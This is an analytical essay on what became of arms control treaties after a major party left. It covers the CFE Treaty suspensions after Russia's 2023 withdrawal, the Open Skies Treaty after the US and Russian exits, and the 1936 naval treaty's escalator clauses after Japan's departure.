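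Belarus responded with a law of 16 October 2023 that suspended its own commitments toward Poland and Czechia, according to Pozirk's *Belarus suspends conventional armed forces treaty with Poland, Czechia* (2023). In its notice to the depositary on 30 October, Belarus cited Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which covers breach, and promised to perform the treaty toward all the other parties "properly and in good faith". Belaruski Hajun's *Belarus is going to suspend the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (2023) reports that the Belarusian defence ministry had also accused Poland of violating the treaty by buying weapons and enlarging its forces. The accusation about weapons is weak, since Poland was below its ceilings. The complaint about withheld data is more serious, because withholding data is the kind of breach that allows a party to suspend a treaty toward the state responsible.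 Poland objected on 28 November. It had stopped performing the treaty toward Belarus eight months earlier and had already announced that it would suspend the treaty toward all parties.

The Polish government did not think it would be enough for the other allies to suspend treaty cooperation only with Belarus, as Poland had done. Its explanatory note to the suspension bill, the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, described inspections and data exchange under the treaty as a threat to national security, "in particular" where they involved Russia's partners in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance. Three of those partners, Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, were parties to the CFE Treaty.

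Leakage undermines the distinction between divisible and indivisible obligations. A state can legally send its figures to 28 parties and withhold them from one, but this works only if all 28 keep the figures confidential, which the state cannot control. To prevent leaks, it must also withhold the figures from states friendly to the defector, and it needs a legal ground against each of them. The allies avoided this difficulty by suspending the treaty toward all parties at once.

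### Twenty-six notices

By late August 2026, 26 of the 29 remaining parties had notified the depositary that they were suspending the whole treaty. These are all 22 NATO members in the treaty, plus Georgia, Moldova, Belarus and Kazakhstan. None has withdrawn. In the table, "changed circumstances" covers every notice that relies on the substance of Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, and an asterisk marks those that cite the Article by number.

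| Party | Notice | Legal ground | Delay before effect | Return reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 6 Nov 2023 | None named; claims "special urgency" | 1 day | Not stated |
| Belgium | 7 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances | 3 months | Not stated |
| Canada | 7 Nov 2023 | None named | 3 months | Not stated |
| Czech Republic | 7 Nov 2023 | None named | No date given | Implied ("temporarily") |
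| Denmark | 7 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances | 150 days | Yes |
| France | 7 Nov 2023 | None named | 30 days | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 7 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances* | No date given | Not stated |
| Netherlands | 7 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances | 30 days | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | 7 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances | 30 days | Not stated |
| United States | 7 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances* | 30 days | Yes |
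| Greece | 9 Nov 2023 | None named | No date given | Implied ("as long as necessary") |
| Germany | 10 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances | 150 days | Yes |
| Romania | 14 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances | 30 days | Not stated |
| Iceland | 15 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances | 150 days | Yes |
| Georgia | 22 Nov 2023 | None named | No date given | Not stated |
| Norway | 23 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances | 90 days | Yes |
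| Portugal | 24 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances* | About 3 months | Yes |
| Italy | 28 Nov 2023 | Changed circumstances* | 9 days | Yes |
| Slovakia | 12 Dec 2023 | Changed circumstances | No date given | Not stated |
| Türkiye | 9 Apr 2024 | None named | Took effect the day before | Yes |
| Hungary | 30 Apr 2024 | None named | 3 months (wording unclear) | Not stated |
| Poland | 4 Jun 2024 | Changed circumstances* | Took effect 12 days before | Not stated |
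| Moldova | 4 Jun 2024 | Changed circumstances* | 150 days | Not stated |
| Belarus | 12 Jun 2024 | Breach (Article 60) | No date given | Not stated |
| Spain | 1 Jul 2024 | Changed circumstances* | 3 months | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | 2 Dec 2025 | None named | No date given | Not stated |

The allies had agreed to suspend the treaty, but they stopped being bound by it at very different times. Bulgaria was free of its ceilings after one day, while Spain stayed bound until about October 2024. Poland stopped implementing the treaty immediately in November 2023, according to Graef, but sent its formal notice seven months later, after parliament had passed the necessary law. In the lower house, 435 of the 440 members present voted for it (Notes from Poland, 2024). No party objected to the uneven timing, which suggests that none expected an ally to build tanks during the few months when others were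 still bound.

Portugal followed the Vienna Convention's procedure most carefully. It announced that it intended to suspend the treaty, asked the depositary to tell it of any objections within three months, and confirmed the suspension after none arrived. Bulgaria, the Netherlands and the United States claimed urgency, the only exception to the three-month wait. Denmark, Germany, Iceland and Moldova gave 150 days' notice, the treaty's notice period for withdrawal. Germany also declared that Russia's actions had harmed its "supreme interests", the treaty's test for withdrawal. This is close to Russia's 2008 argument that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. The United States, which had rejected Russia's suspension, avoided that argument and relied on the customary rule on changed circumstances.

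### Why the notices rely on changed circumstances

Sixteen of the 26 governments relied on changed circumstances, and only Belarus invoked a breach. The other nine named no recognised legal ground, though Canada came close by writing that Russia's withdrawal would change the conditions behind the treaty.

The allies based their suspension on changed circumstances, a plea courts almost never accept, even though they had accused Russia of breaking the treaty since 2007. Russia was no longer a party, so nothing it did after 7 November 2023 could count as a breach, and the United States conceded in its notice that the withdrawal was "consistent with a general right" in the treaty. The allies could still have invoked the sixteen years of non-performance before that date, but they would have had to explain why a breach they had tolerated since 2007 suddenly justified suspension. A party can also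 lose the right to invoke a breach by carrying on as if the treaty were in force. Invoking a breach by Belarus would have meant proving one. Poland's explanatory note gives a simpler reason, that the treaty has no clause on suspension, so the basis had to come from Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a change that the parties did not foresee. The United States and Italy, in nearly identical notices, argued that nobody in 1990 had foreseen a full-scale invasion of one party by another. Norway and Portugal relied on Russia's withdrawal alone, which is harder to defend because the treaty's exit clause anticipates withdrawal. Portugal nevertheless described Russia's membership as an essential basis of its own consent.

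The change must also radically transform the obligations that remain. Germany made the most candid attempt to show this. It wrote that, because of the treaty's design and "Russia's weight as a State Party", its duties had become "to a large extent unilateral obligations" and had lost "their most substantial reward". Belgium and Luxembourg called their remaining obligations "excessively burdensome and unreasonable". These are good political reasons for leaving a treaty, but they are open to doubt as legal reasons because each country's tank ceiling had not changed. Germany's duties had also been one-sided for most of the period since 2007. In November 2023 it lost the prospect that Russia would resume compliance, and its notice refers to a "definite withdrawal".

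No party objected to any of the sixteen notices, so no court or conciliator has examined the argument. The only recorded objection to a suspension after 2022 is Poland's against Belarus.

Ten governments expressly left open a return to the treaty. Some, such as the United States and Iceland, linked it to a reversal of the changed circumstances, which would require Russia to change course on both the war and the treaty. Graef and Hernández regard this as largely theoretical. The 1990 treaty also made no provision for new members, so Russia would presumably need the agreement of every remaining party to come back. Poland was the least interested in a return. A deputy foreign minister told the Sejm that Poland had wanted to terminate the treaty but could not get the other allies to agree.

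### The last parties

Belarus extended its suspension to all parties in June 2024, under a law that President Lukashenko had signed on 24 May. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement in connection with the suspension of the Treaty* (2024) claims that Belarus had "faithfully and fully" met its obligations for more than thirty years. Belarus had little reason to continue, because every NATO member except Spain had already sent its notice, and Belarus would have been reporting its forces to states that no longer reported theirs.

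Kazakhstan gave the most recent notice in December 2025, when it informed the depositary that its president had decreed a suspension. It gave no reason. The Dutch Treaty Database showed no later notice when last checked in the summer of 2026.

Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine have not notified a suspension, but Ukraine stopped implementing the treaty when the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. It had already stopped implementing it toward Russia in early 2015, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). Armenia and Azerbaijan had long records of exceeding their limits or misreporting their forces. The three are still formally bound to observe ceilings, exchange data and accept inspections among themselves, so the treaty has not quite collapsed altogether, but little of it remains in practice.

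### Restraint after the obligations lapsed

Giveh and Kimball report that American officials described the step as a suspension of legal obligations only, so each state could continue parts of the treaty voluntarily. Germany went furthest, announcing on the day of the NATO statement that it intended to keep to its national ceilings and was willing to go on sharing data with interested European countries. The foreign office repeated the promise about ceilings in December 2025, twenty months after Germany's suspension took effect. It added that the German armed forces were keeping their verification capabilities so they could continue certain inspections with interested partners.

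Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands promised to work with countries that shared their principles to reduce military risk. Several allies planned to inspect one another outside the treaty, partly to preserve their skills. According to Graef and Hernández, some national verification units had already shrunk to a handful of people. It is unclear how many voluntary inspections have taken place since.

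Germany's promise constrains it little for now. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom together have fewer than 950 tanks, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland to have more tanks than UK, Germany, France and Italy combined* (2025), while the old treaty allowed Poland alone 1,630. The promise may constrain Germany more as it expands its armoured forces, but the government can drop it without breaking the treaty. Still, the promise gives other European countries a rough idea of what to expect. It also avoids the leakage problem, because Germany can keep to a ceiling without sending anyone data and can choose which partners receive its figures.

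The Vienna Document has the same advantage because its commitments are political, so a government can refuse to carry them out toward Belarus without breaking the law. Russia suspended inspections under it in February 2022 and stopped sending its annual data that year, but the document remained in effect, and American officials said in November 2023 that the United States would comply with it fully.

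### Poland's tank orders

Poland is the clearest test of whether the old limits would have kept anyone from buying weapons, because no other NATO member in the treaty has ordered heavy weapons on the same scale since 2022. Its limits were 1,630 tanks, 2,150 armoured combat vehicles, 1,610 artillery pieces, 460 combat aircraft and 130 attack helicopters. When the Sejm voted in March 2024, Poland was far below most of these limits.

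Poland had widened the gap by giving Ukraine more than 400 tanks in the first months of the war. Shephard Media's *Poland advances plans for new armoured vehicles from South Korea* describes the replacement plan of July 2022, a framework agreement for 1,000 South Korean K2 tanks and more than 600 howitzers. Poland also planned to buy 366 American Abrams tanks and 288 South Korean rocket launchers, according to Mitzer and Oliemans (2022).

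However, Poland has ordered far fewer than the 1,000 K2s in its framework agreement. After a second K2 contract in August 2025, Notes from Poland put the future fleet at just over 1,100 tanks, including 235 German Leopards and 150 older Polish PT-91s. Army Recognition's *Poland to become top tank power in Europe* gives a higher figure of 1,370 once all current programmes are complete. These totals are about 500 and 260 tanks below the old ceiling. *Poland receives first K2 MBTs under second executive contract* (Fiorenza 2026) reports that the first 28 K2s under the second contract arrived on 24 August 2026, so the fleet will take some time to reach even the lower figure.

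If Poland bought all 1,000 K2s and all 366 Abrams and kept every Leopard and PT-91, it would have 1,751 tanks, 121 above the ceiling. But Poland signed the framework in July 2022, while the treaty still bound it and more than fifteen months before NATO's announcement. The ceiling would have been an inconvenience some years later, when Poland could have retired the PT-91s to stay within it or asked another member of its treaty group to give up part of its allowance.

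Poland's plans also fit within its ceilings in other categories. Overt Defense's *Poland Suspends Membership of Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2024) lists up to 96 Apache attack helicopters, against a limit of 130, and more than 1,600 modern infantry fighting vehicles. The vehicle figure excludes older armoured vehicles that Poland might keep, so the margin there could be narrower. Overt Defense judged Poland unlikely to exceed any of its ceilings soon and called the suspension symbolic for the time being. There are no longer any treaty data to show whether Russia, Belarus and Ukraine exceed their ceilings.

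### War, lost slack, leakage and withdrawal

The war alone does not explain why the allies stopped when they did, since they had kept observing the CFE Treaty for twenty months after the invasion. In February 2023 Russia declared that it was suspending New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of State reports that the United States called the suspension invalid and withheld data, notifications and inspections, but remained within the treaty's central limits. That same year, the United States dropped its limits under the CFE Treaty, which Russia had left. The comparison is imperfect because New START had only two parties, but it suggests that the invasion was not enough to make Washington abandon a numerical limit.

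There is only weak evidence that the treaty's ceilings on total equipment had begun to constrain the parties. Even Poland had no immediate need to exceed its ceilings, and Germany offered to keep to its own. However, the treaty also restricted where the parties could station equipment and required them to report changes. Those rules may hinder a government that wants to send an armoured brigade to Romania or Norway at short notice, even if it is well below its tank limit. The White House was probably referring to these rules when it mentioned restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises. France, Italy, Romania and the United States also expressly suspended the flank agreement.

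Unlike the other reasons, the risk of leakage, that Belarus might pass data to Russia, explains why the Czech Republic and Poland stopped performing toward Belarus before Russia had announced its withdrawal, and why the allies could not simply continue their 2011 arrangement. But none of the notices mentions this risk, and the French and German notices name Belarus only as a supporter of the war. The best official support for this explanation is the Polish explanatory note, which was written for a parliament that already wanted to suspend. Leakage also doesn't explain why the allies gave up the ceilings, which give an enemy no information. If leakage had been the only problem, the allies could have tried to suspend just the articles on data and inspections and kept the ceilings in force.

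The date of the suspension matches Russia's formal withdrawal exactly, but the allies still had a choice. The treaty continued by default among the other 29 parties, and Graef and Hernández note that NATO could have kept implementing it to preserve expertise and its relations with the non-NATO parties. The allies took more than six months to settle on suspension. One consideration was that doing nothing after Russia's withdrawal would send the wrong signal, as an American official told the Wall Street Journal, according to TASS.

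The most plausible explanation is that the war made it dangerous for treaty data to leak to Russia, and Russia's withdrawal removed the main reason for tolerating that risk. As long as Russia was formally a party, the NATO allies could present their own compliance as an invitation to return. After it left, they were giving data to states friendly to Russia and observing limits under a treaty that could no longer bind the country they most wanted to limit. If Russia had only continued its suspension, more governments would probably have suspended their obligations toward Belarus one by one, and the ceilings might well have stayed in force.

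### What Russia gained and lost by leaving

Russia gained little by withdrawing, because it had already suspended the treaty in 2007. Withdrawal gave its forces no additional freedom, but Russia was no longer in breach, and the other parties could no longer demand that it comply in future.

In exchange, Russia lost the legal ceilings on 22 NATO members, which had stayed in force for almost sixteen years after it suspended its own participation. Those ceilings had constrained the alliance only slightly, but they would have mattered more if European rearmament had continued for another decade. Russia also lost whatever it had been learning through Belarus, whose right to NATO's data and to inspections on NATO territory ended as the suspensions took effect. It could no longer invoke the treaty against the deployments it complained about, or against Poland's tank purchases if Poland buys the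 full thousand K2s.

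## The Open Skies Treaty after the United States and Russia left

The Open Skies Treaty lets each member fly unarmed aircraft over the others' territory and photograph what is there. The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, so the 32 remaining parties no longer have the right to fly over either country. Many of them still carry out the treaty, which sets no ceilings on weapons. By contrast, the other parties to the CFE Treaty gave up their weapons ceilings after Russia withdrew from it in 2023.

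### How the flights work

President Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights to the Soviet Union in July 1955, but Moscow rejected the idea as a cover for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiations in 1990, and the treaty opened for signature in March 1992. It entered into force on 1 January 2002.

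Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* lists quotas of 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 each for Canada and larger European members such as France and Germany. The members also agree each year who may fly over whom. They do this in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a standing body in Vienna that decides by consensus, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*.

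When a visiting team arrives, the host briefs it on weather and airspace, and the team submits a flight plan. The host then has four hours to propose changes, but these cannot keep any point of its territory out of view. The team must finish its mission within 96 hours, with representatives of both countries on board. Any other member can afterwards request the images at cost (The Wilson Quarterly, 2021), which matters most to the many members that have few satellites or none. A country without a suitable aircraft can lease one or join another member's flight.

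A member can refuse flights from one state while still admitting them from others, as Georgia has done with Russia since 2012. But every member must consent to the yearly division of quotas, so a dispute between two members can stop flights for all of them. In 2018 the dispute between Georgia and Russia prevented an agreement on quotas, and no regular quota flights took place that year.

### The American case and Russia's reply

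The U.S. State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) details the American complaints and finds that Russia violated the treaty on three counts.

The first concerned Kaliningrad, the heavily militarised Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Flights from Kubinka, the airfield that serves western Russia, may cover up to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 Russia limited the portion over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres, too few to see all of it. The United States replied that the treaty allows no such limit. Russia justified the limit by claiming that a long Polish flight over the region that year had endangered civil aircraft. It enforced the limit three times in 2019, but in February 2020 it let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over the region. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States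 from the Treaty on Open Skies*, finds the motive unclear but suggests that Russia may have wanted to influence the American debate about leaving.

Russia had refused since 2010 to let observers fly within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty forbids flights that close to the border of a non-member state, and Russia classed both regions as non-member states. The other parties regarded them as part of Georgia, a member. In April 2018 Russia offered to open the strip if Georgia admitted Russian flights again. A year later Russia still turned down an American, Swedish and German flight plan that entered the strip.

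The third complaint was that in September 2019 Russia blocked a single flight, by an American and Canadian crew, over a large military exercise near Orenburg after approving their plan. Russia said it could not guarantee the crew's safety. The crew offered to fly at 37,000 feet, but Russia refused again, even though its own airspace notice permitted flights above 27,000 feet. That second refusal makes the safety argument hard to accept. It also prevented observation while an army was on the move, which is when a treaty meant to build trust is most useful.

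The United States had first tried milder steps, which it described as reversible and permitted by the treaty. In 2017 it limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres and stopped offering overnight stays at some airfields. Russia responded with similar restrictions and did not change its policy on Kaliningrad or Georgia. On 21 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave in six months but might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Russia denied any violation, and its foreign ministry later called the American reason a "fictitious pretext", according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty*.

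At least some of the restrictions clearly broke the treaty, so "fictitious" is too strong. It is more doubtful that they justified leaving. They affected a small part of Russian territory, and the State Department did not formally call Russia's conduct a violation in the public versions of its reports until 2018, eight years after the restriction near Georgia began. Davis notes that no other party thought the violations serious enough to endanger the treaty. On 22 May, ten NATO members and two partner countries, Finland and Sweden, said they shared the concerns about Russia, regretted the American decision and would continue to carry out the treaty.

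On 5 October 2020, before the American withdrawal took effect on 22 November, the members agreed on a full distribution of flights for 2021. Russia replaced the flights it would have made over the United States with flights over Europe.

### Russia's demand for assurances

After the United States left, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might give Washington the pictures. But Russia also had an advantage, because it could still photograph American forces at European bases while the United States could not fly over Russia at all. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers had warned about this in May 2020.

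Russia wanted to close the first gap and keep its own access. On 12 November 2020 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said the other parties must "legally confirm in writing" that they would allow flights over all their territory, including any American bases there, and would not pass data on flights over Russia to the United States. Graef describes what followed in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. On 11 December Russia proposed new data security rules to the commission, which planned to discuss them on 25 January. On 22 December the Russian foreign ministry bypassed the commission and told the other parties in a note that Russia would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the proposal in legally binding form before 1 January.

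Sixteen European parties, including France and Germany, rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to continue talks in the commission. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it was starting its domestic withdrawal procedure.

The assurance about bases would have been easy for the Europeans to give, because the treaty already required them to open their whole territory. The promise about data was harder to make credible. Russia could not have checked whether an allied officer had shown a photograph to an American colleague, and Putin had said on 17 December that allied flights would "make everything available to our US partners". NATO later faced the same leakage problem with Belarus in the CFE Treaty, with the sides reversed. There is no public evidence that any ally passed on images, and allies had little opportunity to do so, because around the time of Lavrov's demand Russia introduced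 quarantine rules for foreign crews that in practice ruled out most flights over its territory.

Russia probably left more because of the American exit than because of the dispute over data assurances. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) quotes the Russian complaint that the American exit had "seriously upset the balance of interests". In February 2021 Russian officials were still saying that they could reconsider if the United States clearly signalled that it would return, but they did not make the Europeans the same offer in exchange for signed assurances. Joe Biden had criticised the American withdrawal as a candidate, but rejoining would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The State Department warned in a memo of 31 March that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". Putin sent the withdrawal bill to parliament on 9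 May, and on 27 May the United States told Russia that it would not rejoin. Putin signed the law on 7 June, and Russia notified the depositaries, Canada and Hungary, on 18 June. Its withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021.

### The flights since 2021

The remaining parties promised to continue the treaty, but they had lost access to the territory they most wanted to observe. Almost a third of all earlier flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. At the quota conference in October 2021, some members applied to fly over Russia in 2022, but Russia declined. By the end of 2021, the members had not agreed on any quotas for 2022.

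The remaining members were also short of aircraft. Graef counted eight countries with certified planes, but Bulgaria had stopped flying, Canada and France shared one set of sensors, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing out its plane. Germany and Romania were still getting new aircraft certified.

Neither a full count of flights since then nor the later quota distributions appear to be public. The best official evidence is the German Federal Foreign Office's arms control report for 2025, published in June 2026, which lists twelve flights that Germany carried out, joined or received.

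| Dates in 2025 | Flown by | Over |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 May | Germany | Norway |
| 19–23 May | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Germany, Belgium, Netherlands, Luxembourg |
| 2–6 June | Germany | Georgia |
| 16–20 June | Germany | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania |
| 6–12 July | Germany | Canada |
| 21–25 July | France | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 18–22 August | Germany | Czech Republic |
| 1–5 September | Canada | Georgia |
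| 13–17 October | Germany | Romania |
| 27–31 October | United Kingdom | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 3–7 November | Germany | France |
| 24–28 November | Germany | Portugal, Spain |

By number of flights, Germany was at least as active as before. The German Federal Foreign Office puts the total since 2002 at more than 1,500 flights and Germany's share at just over 12 per cent, an average of eight or nine a year. The comparison is rough because the 2025 list includes training flights without identifying them.

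On seven of the twelve flights, a NATO member flew over other NATO members, although Graef wrote in 2022 that NATO members did not do this. Some of these were presumably the training flights. Graef had expected Western interest to move to Belarus and Ukraine, and possibly to Georgia and Bosnia. None of the twelve flights went over Belarus or Ukraine, which was at war, but two went over Georgia and two over Bosnia.

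These four flights, and Bosnia's own flight over Germany and its neighbours, are the best evidence that the treaty still has a use beyond practice. Georgia has Russian troops on its territory, and Bosnia is a small country outside NATO that can still inspect four NATO members from the air. The flights among allies are much like the voluntary inspections that have replaced those of the CFE Treaty. In 2025 Germany inspected four NATO members and received teams from five, so governments can apparently keep up that kind of activity without a treaty in force. But Open Skies gives Georgia and Bosnia a legal right to take part, which does not depend on an ally's goodwill.

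The treaty's institutions have also continued to operate. Germany's new Airbus A319 is in service, and other countries borrow it for their own flights. The consultative commission met in April, July and October 2025. The OSCE describes monthly plenary meetings, so the commission may be meeting less often, or the German report may leave out routine meetings. The members held their fifth review conference in Vienna in October, where Germany supported strengthening and developing the treaty. The June 2026 report mentions no further departures from Open Skies, although it lists several from the landmine treaty. Flight figures for 2026 do not seem to be available yet.

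The treaty has lasted partly because it requires little of its members. They pay for aircraft and crews and let foreign aircraft photograph their bases, but they accept no limits on their weapons or forces. Neither withdrawal therefore left the remaining members bound by limits that the departing state had escaped. This also makes their decision to stay weak evidence that they would have kept an arms ceiling after a similar withdrawal.

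### What the two powers lost

The United States lost its flights over Russia and its right to request other members' images. It could manage without most of the images because its satellites can often match or exceed the quality of Open Skies cameras. But satellites follow fixed orbits, their ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud, and a government cannot always share their images. Congress, which thought the administration had broken domestic law by leaving, also worried about losing diplomatic exchanges and contact between the two militaries. It ordered a report on how the government would replace them.

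The United States ended Russian flights over its territory by leaving the treaty, and it no longer needed the two new observation planes it had budgeted for. It did not obtain the Russian compliance it had given as its aim. Its allies had no part in the decision but probably lost more than it did, because the American exit led to the Russian one and many of them had no satellites of their own to replace the flights over Russia.

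Russia could no longer make treaty flights over the United States after the American withdrawal, or over Europe, including American bases there, after its own, though it still had satellites. Belarus remained a party, and Russia offered to supply it with aircraft and sensors if it stayed, which might have given Moscow some access to images. But Belarus had no aircraft of its own and decided neither to conduct nor to receive flights in 2022, so this arrangement was of little use to Russia at first. Leaving the treaty did let Russia close its whole territory to treaty flights, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

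The United States and Russia also gave up their seats on the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which decides by consensus on applications to join the treaty. If a former member has to apply like any other state, Belarus could block an American return, and any NATO member in the treaty could block a Russian one.

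## Naval limits among Britain, the United States and France after Japan left in 1936

Japan's exit from the naval treaties is a closer parallel to Russia's exit from the CFE Treaty than to an exit from the Open Skies Treaty, because the naval and CFE treaties limited weapons and Open Skies does not. Britain, the United States and France signed a new naval treaty without Japan in March 1936. It contained several release clauses, then called escalator clauses, that allowed them to depart from its limits. In 1938 they used one to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

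### The Washington and London limits

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty in Washington in February 1922. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to a total of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan (three-fifths of the British or American limit), and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed to begin no new capital ships for ten years.

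They extended this pause to the end of 1936 in the London treaty of 1930, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records. Britain, Japan and the United States also accepted tonnage limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not.

### Japan's notice

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty. It had asked the other parties to give notice jointly, but none agreed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Tokyo wanted to abolish the ratios between the navies and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". He added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy aggressively. At the next naval conference, in London, Japan demanded a common upper limit, which would have allowed it a fleet as large as the British or American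 one. The others refused, and Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936.

Under Article 23 of the Washington Treaty, notice from one party ended the treaty for all of them. The 1930 treaty, apart from its rules on submarine warfare, was due to expire on the same day, 31 December 1936. The other parties would then have no naval limits unless they agreed on new ones.

### What the new treaty kept

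Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, regretted in his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that Japan and Italy had not signed the new treaty and that it did not reduce total tonnage. The ratios no longer applied, so each party could build as many ships as it liked. The treaty limited only the size and guns of each ship, which negotiators called qualitative limits. Battleships could still not exceed 35,000 tons, and the limits were 23,000 tons for aircraft carriers, 8,000 for new cruisers and 2,000 for submarines.

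The rest of the treaty dealt mostly with exchanging information. Each party had to announce its building programme in the first four months of every year. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, it also had to send the others the ship's particulars, including its size, its speed, and the number and calibre of its guns. The recipients had to keep this information confidential until the sender published it. The treaty came into force in July 1937 and was to last until the end of 1942.

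### How the release clauses worked

Article 21 of the 1930 treaty let any of the three parties that had accepted its tonnage limits exceed its own total if shipbuilding by a country outside those limits threatened it. That party first had to notify the other two, which could then make proportionate increases. In 1936 Britain invoked the article to keep five old cruisers, and Saito informed Washington that Japan would keep one in response, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*. Japan followed the procedure even though it had given notice to leave, but little was at stake because the treaties would expire within months.

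The 1936 treaty, which NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces, had five such provisions.

| Article | Trigger | Procedure | Permitted departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(2) | A party to the Washington Treaty fails to accept a 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest | None | All parties may use guns of up to 16 inches |
| 6(2) | A party believes that another country's cruisers materially affect its security | Notify the others, with reasons | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, including some with 8-inch guns |
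| 24 | A party is at war and believes its naval defence needs are materially affected | Notify the others, who then consult | Suspend any or all obligations |
| 25 | A country outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits | Notify, consult and wait three months | Exceed the limits on size and guns until the treaty expires |
| 26 | A party believes that some other change of circumstances materially affects its security | Notify, consult and wait three months | Change the current year's building programme |

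Article 25 was the relevant article in 1938. A party that wanted to exceed the treaty's limits under it had to tell the others "precisely the nature and extent of the proposed departures" and its reasons. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, every party, not just the one that gave it, could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

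After a release, a party no longer had to wait four months before laying a keel, but it still had to send the others the ship's particulars first. The drafters had separated this exchange of information, which the remaining parties could continue among themselves, from the ceiling, which a party could not lift only in relation to Japan.

Article 25 covered Japan even though Japan had left the earlier treaties lawfully, but it did not apply to a party that violated the treaty. The other parties might have used Article 26 against a violator, but it allowed them only to change their building programmes, not to build larger ships.

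### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

Britain wanted to reduce the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14. By early 1937, the United States, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had agreed to the 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. The British asked Japan whether it wanted to be alone in opposing the limit. Japan replied that it would not accept limits on the quality of ships without limits on their number, according to Hull's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937). It formally refused on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70* (1937). The limit therefore stayed at 16 inches.

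The delay hurt Britain more than the United States. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the building pause, and had already chosen 14-inch guns for them. It kept those guns on all five ships of the *King George V* class because changing them would have delayed the ships. The United States had not yet chosen its guns, and Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, sent a last inquiry to the Washington Treaty powers in June. After Japan refused again, the Americans put 16-inch guns on their new ships.

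### Japan's refusal to answer

By the time the new treaty came into force, the three governments knew little about Japanese plans because the exchange of information with Japan had ended with the old treaties. In the spring of 1937 the British naval attaché in Tokyo gave the Japanese navy minister a copy of Britain's naval estimates and asked for something similar in return. Two months later he had received no reply, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*.

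On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States sent Japan parallel notes. Foreign secretary Anthony Eden told parliament there were "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning ships above the limits (Hansard, 7 February 1938). The three countries would resume their freedom of action unless Japan could give explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. A member of parliament mentioned a rumoured size of 43,000 tons.

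Japan refused on 12 February. According to *NAVAL BUILDING*, a news report from Tokyo on Papers Past, Japan complained that the notes implied it was violating treaties it had never signed, and offered to discuss limits on numbers first. Japan had no legal duty to answer, which gave the complaint some force. The three governments had not claimed such a duty, however, and had only said what they would infer from a refusal.

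*The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting on 1 March at which the British said that the Japanese ambassador in London had asked, on his own initiative, what assurances would be enough. The Foreign Office wanted Japan to declare that it had no ships above the limits, whether built, under construction or planned for the treaty period. Japan would also have to give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres and warn the others before changing its plans. It would receive similar information in return, and Britain would not need to publish the figures. These terms were easy for a country that was observing the limits, but Japan had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and it never gave the assurances.

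### The problem of proof

Article 25 applied only if a ship above the limits existed, or at least if a government had decided to build one, and none of the three governments could prove that *Yamato* existed. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, called using the Article "open to serious objection" because there was no "completely convincing evidence". The French had not been able to confirm the reports either.

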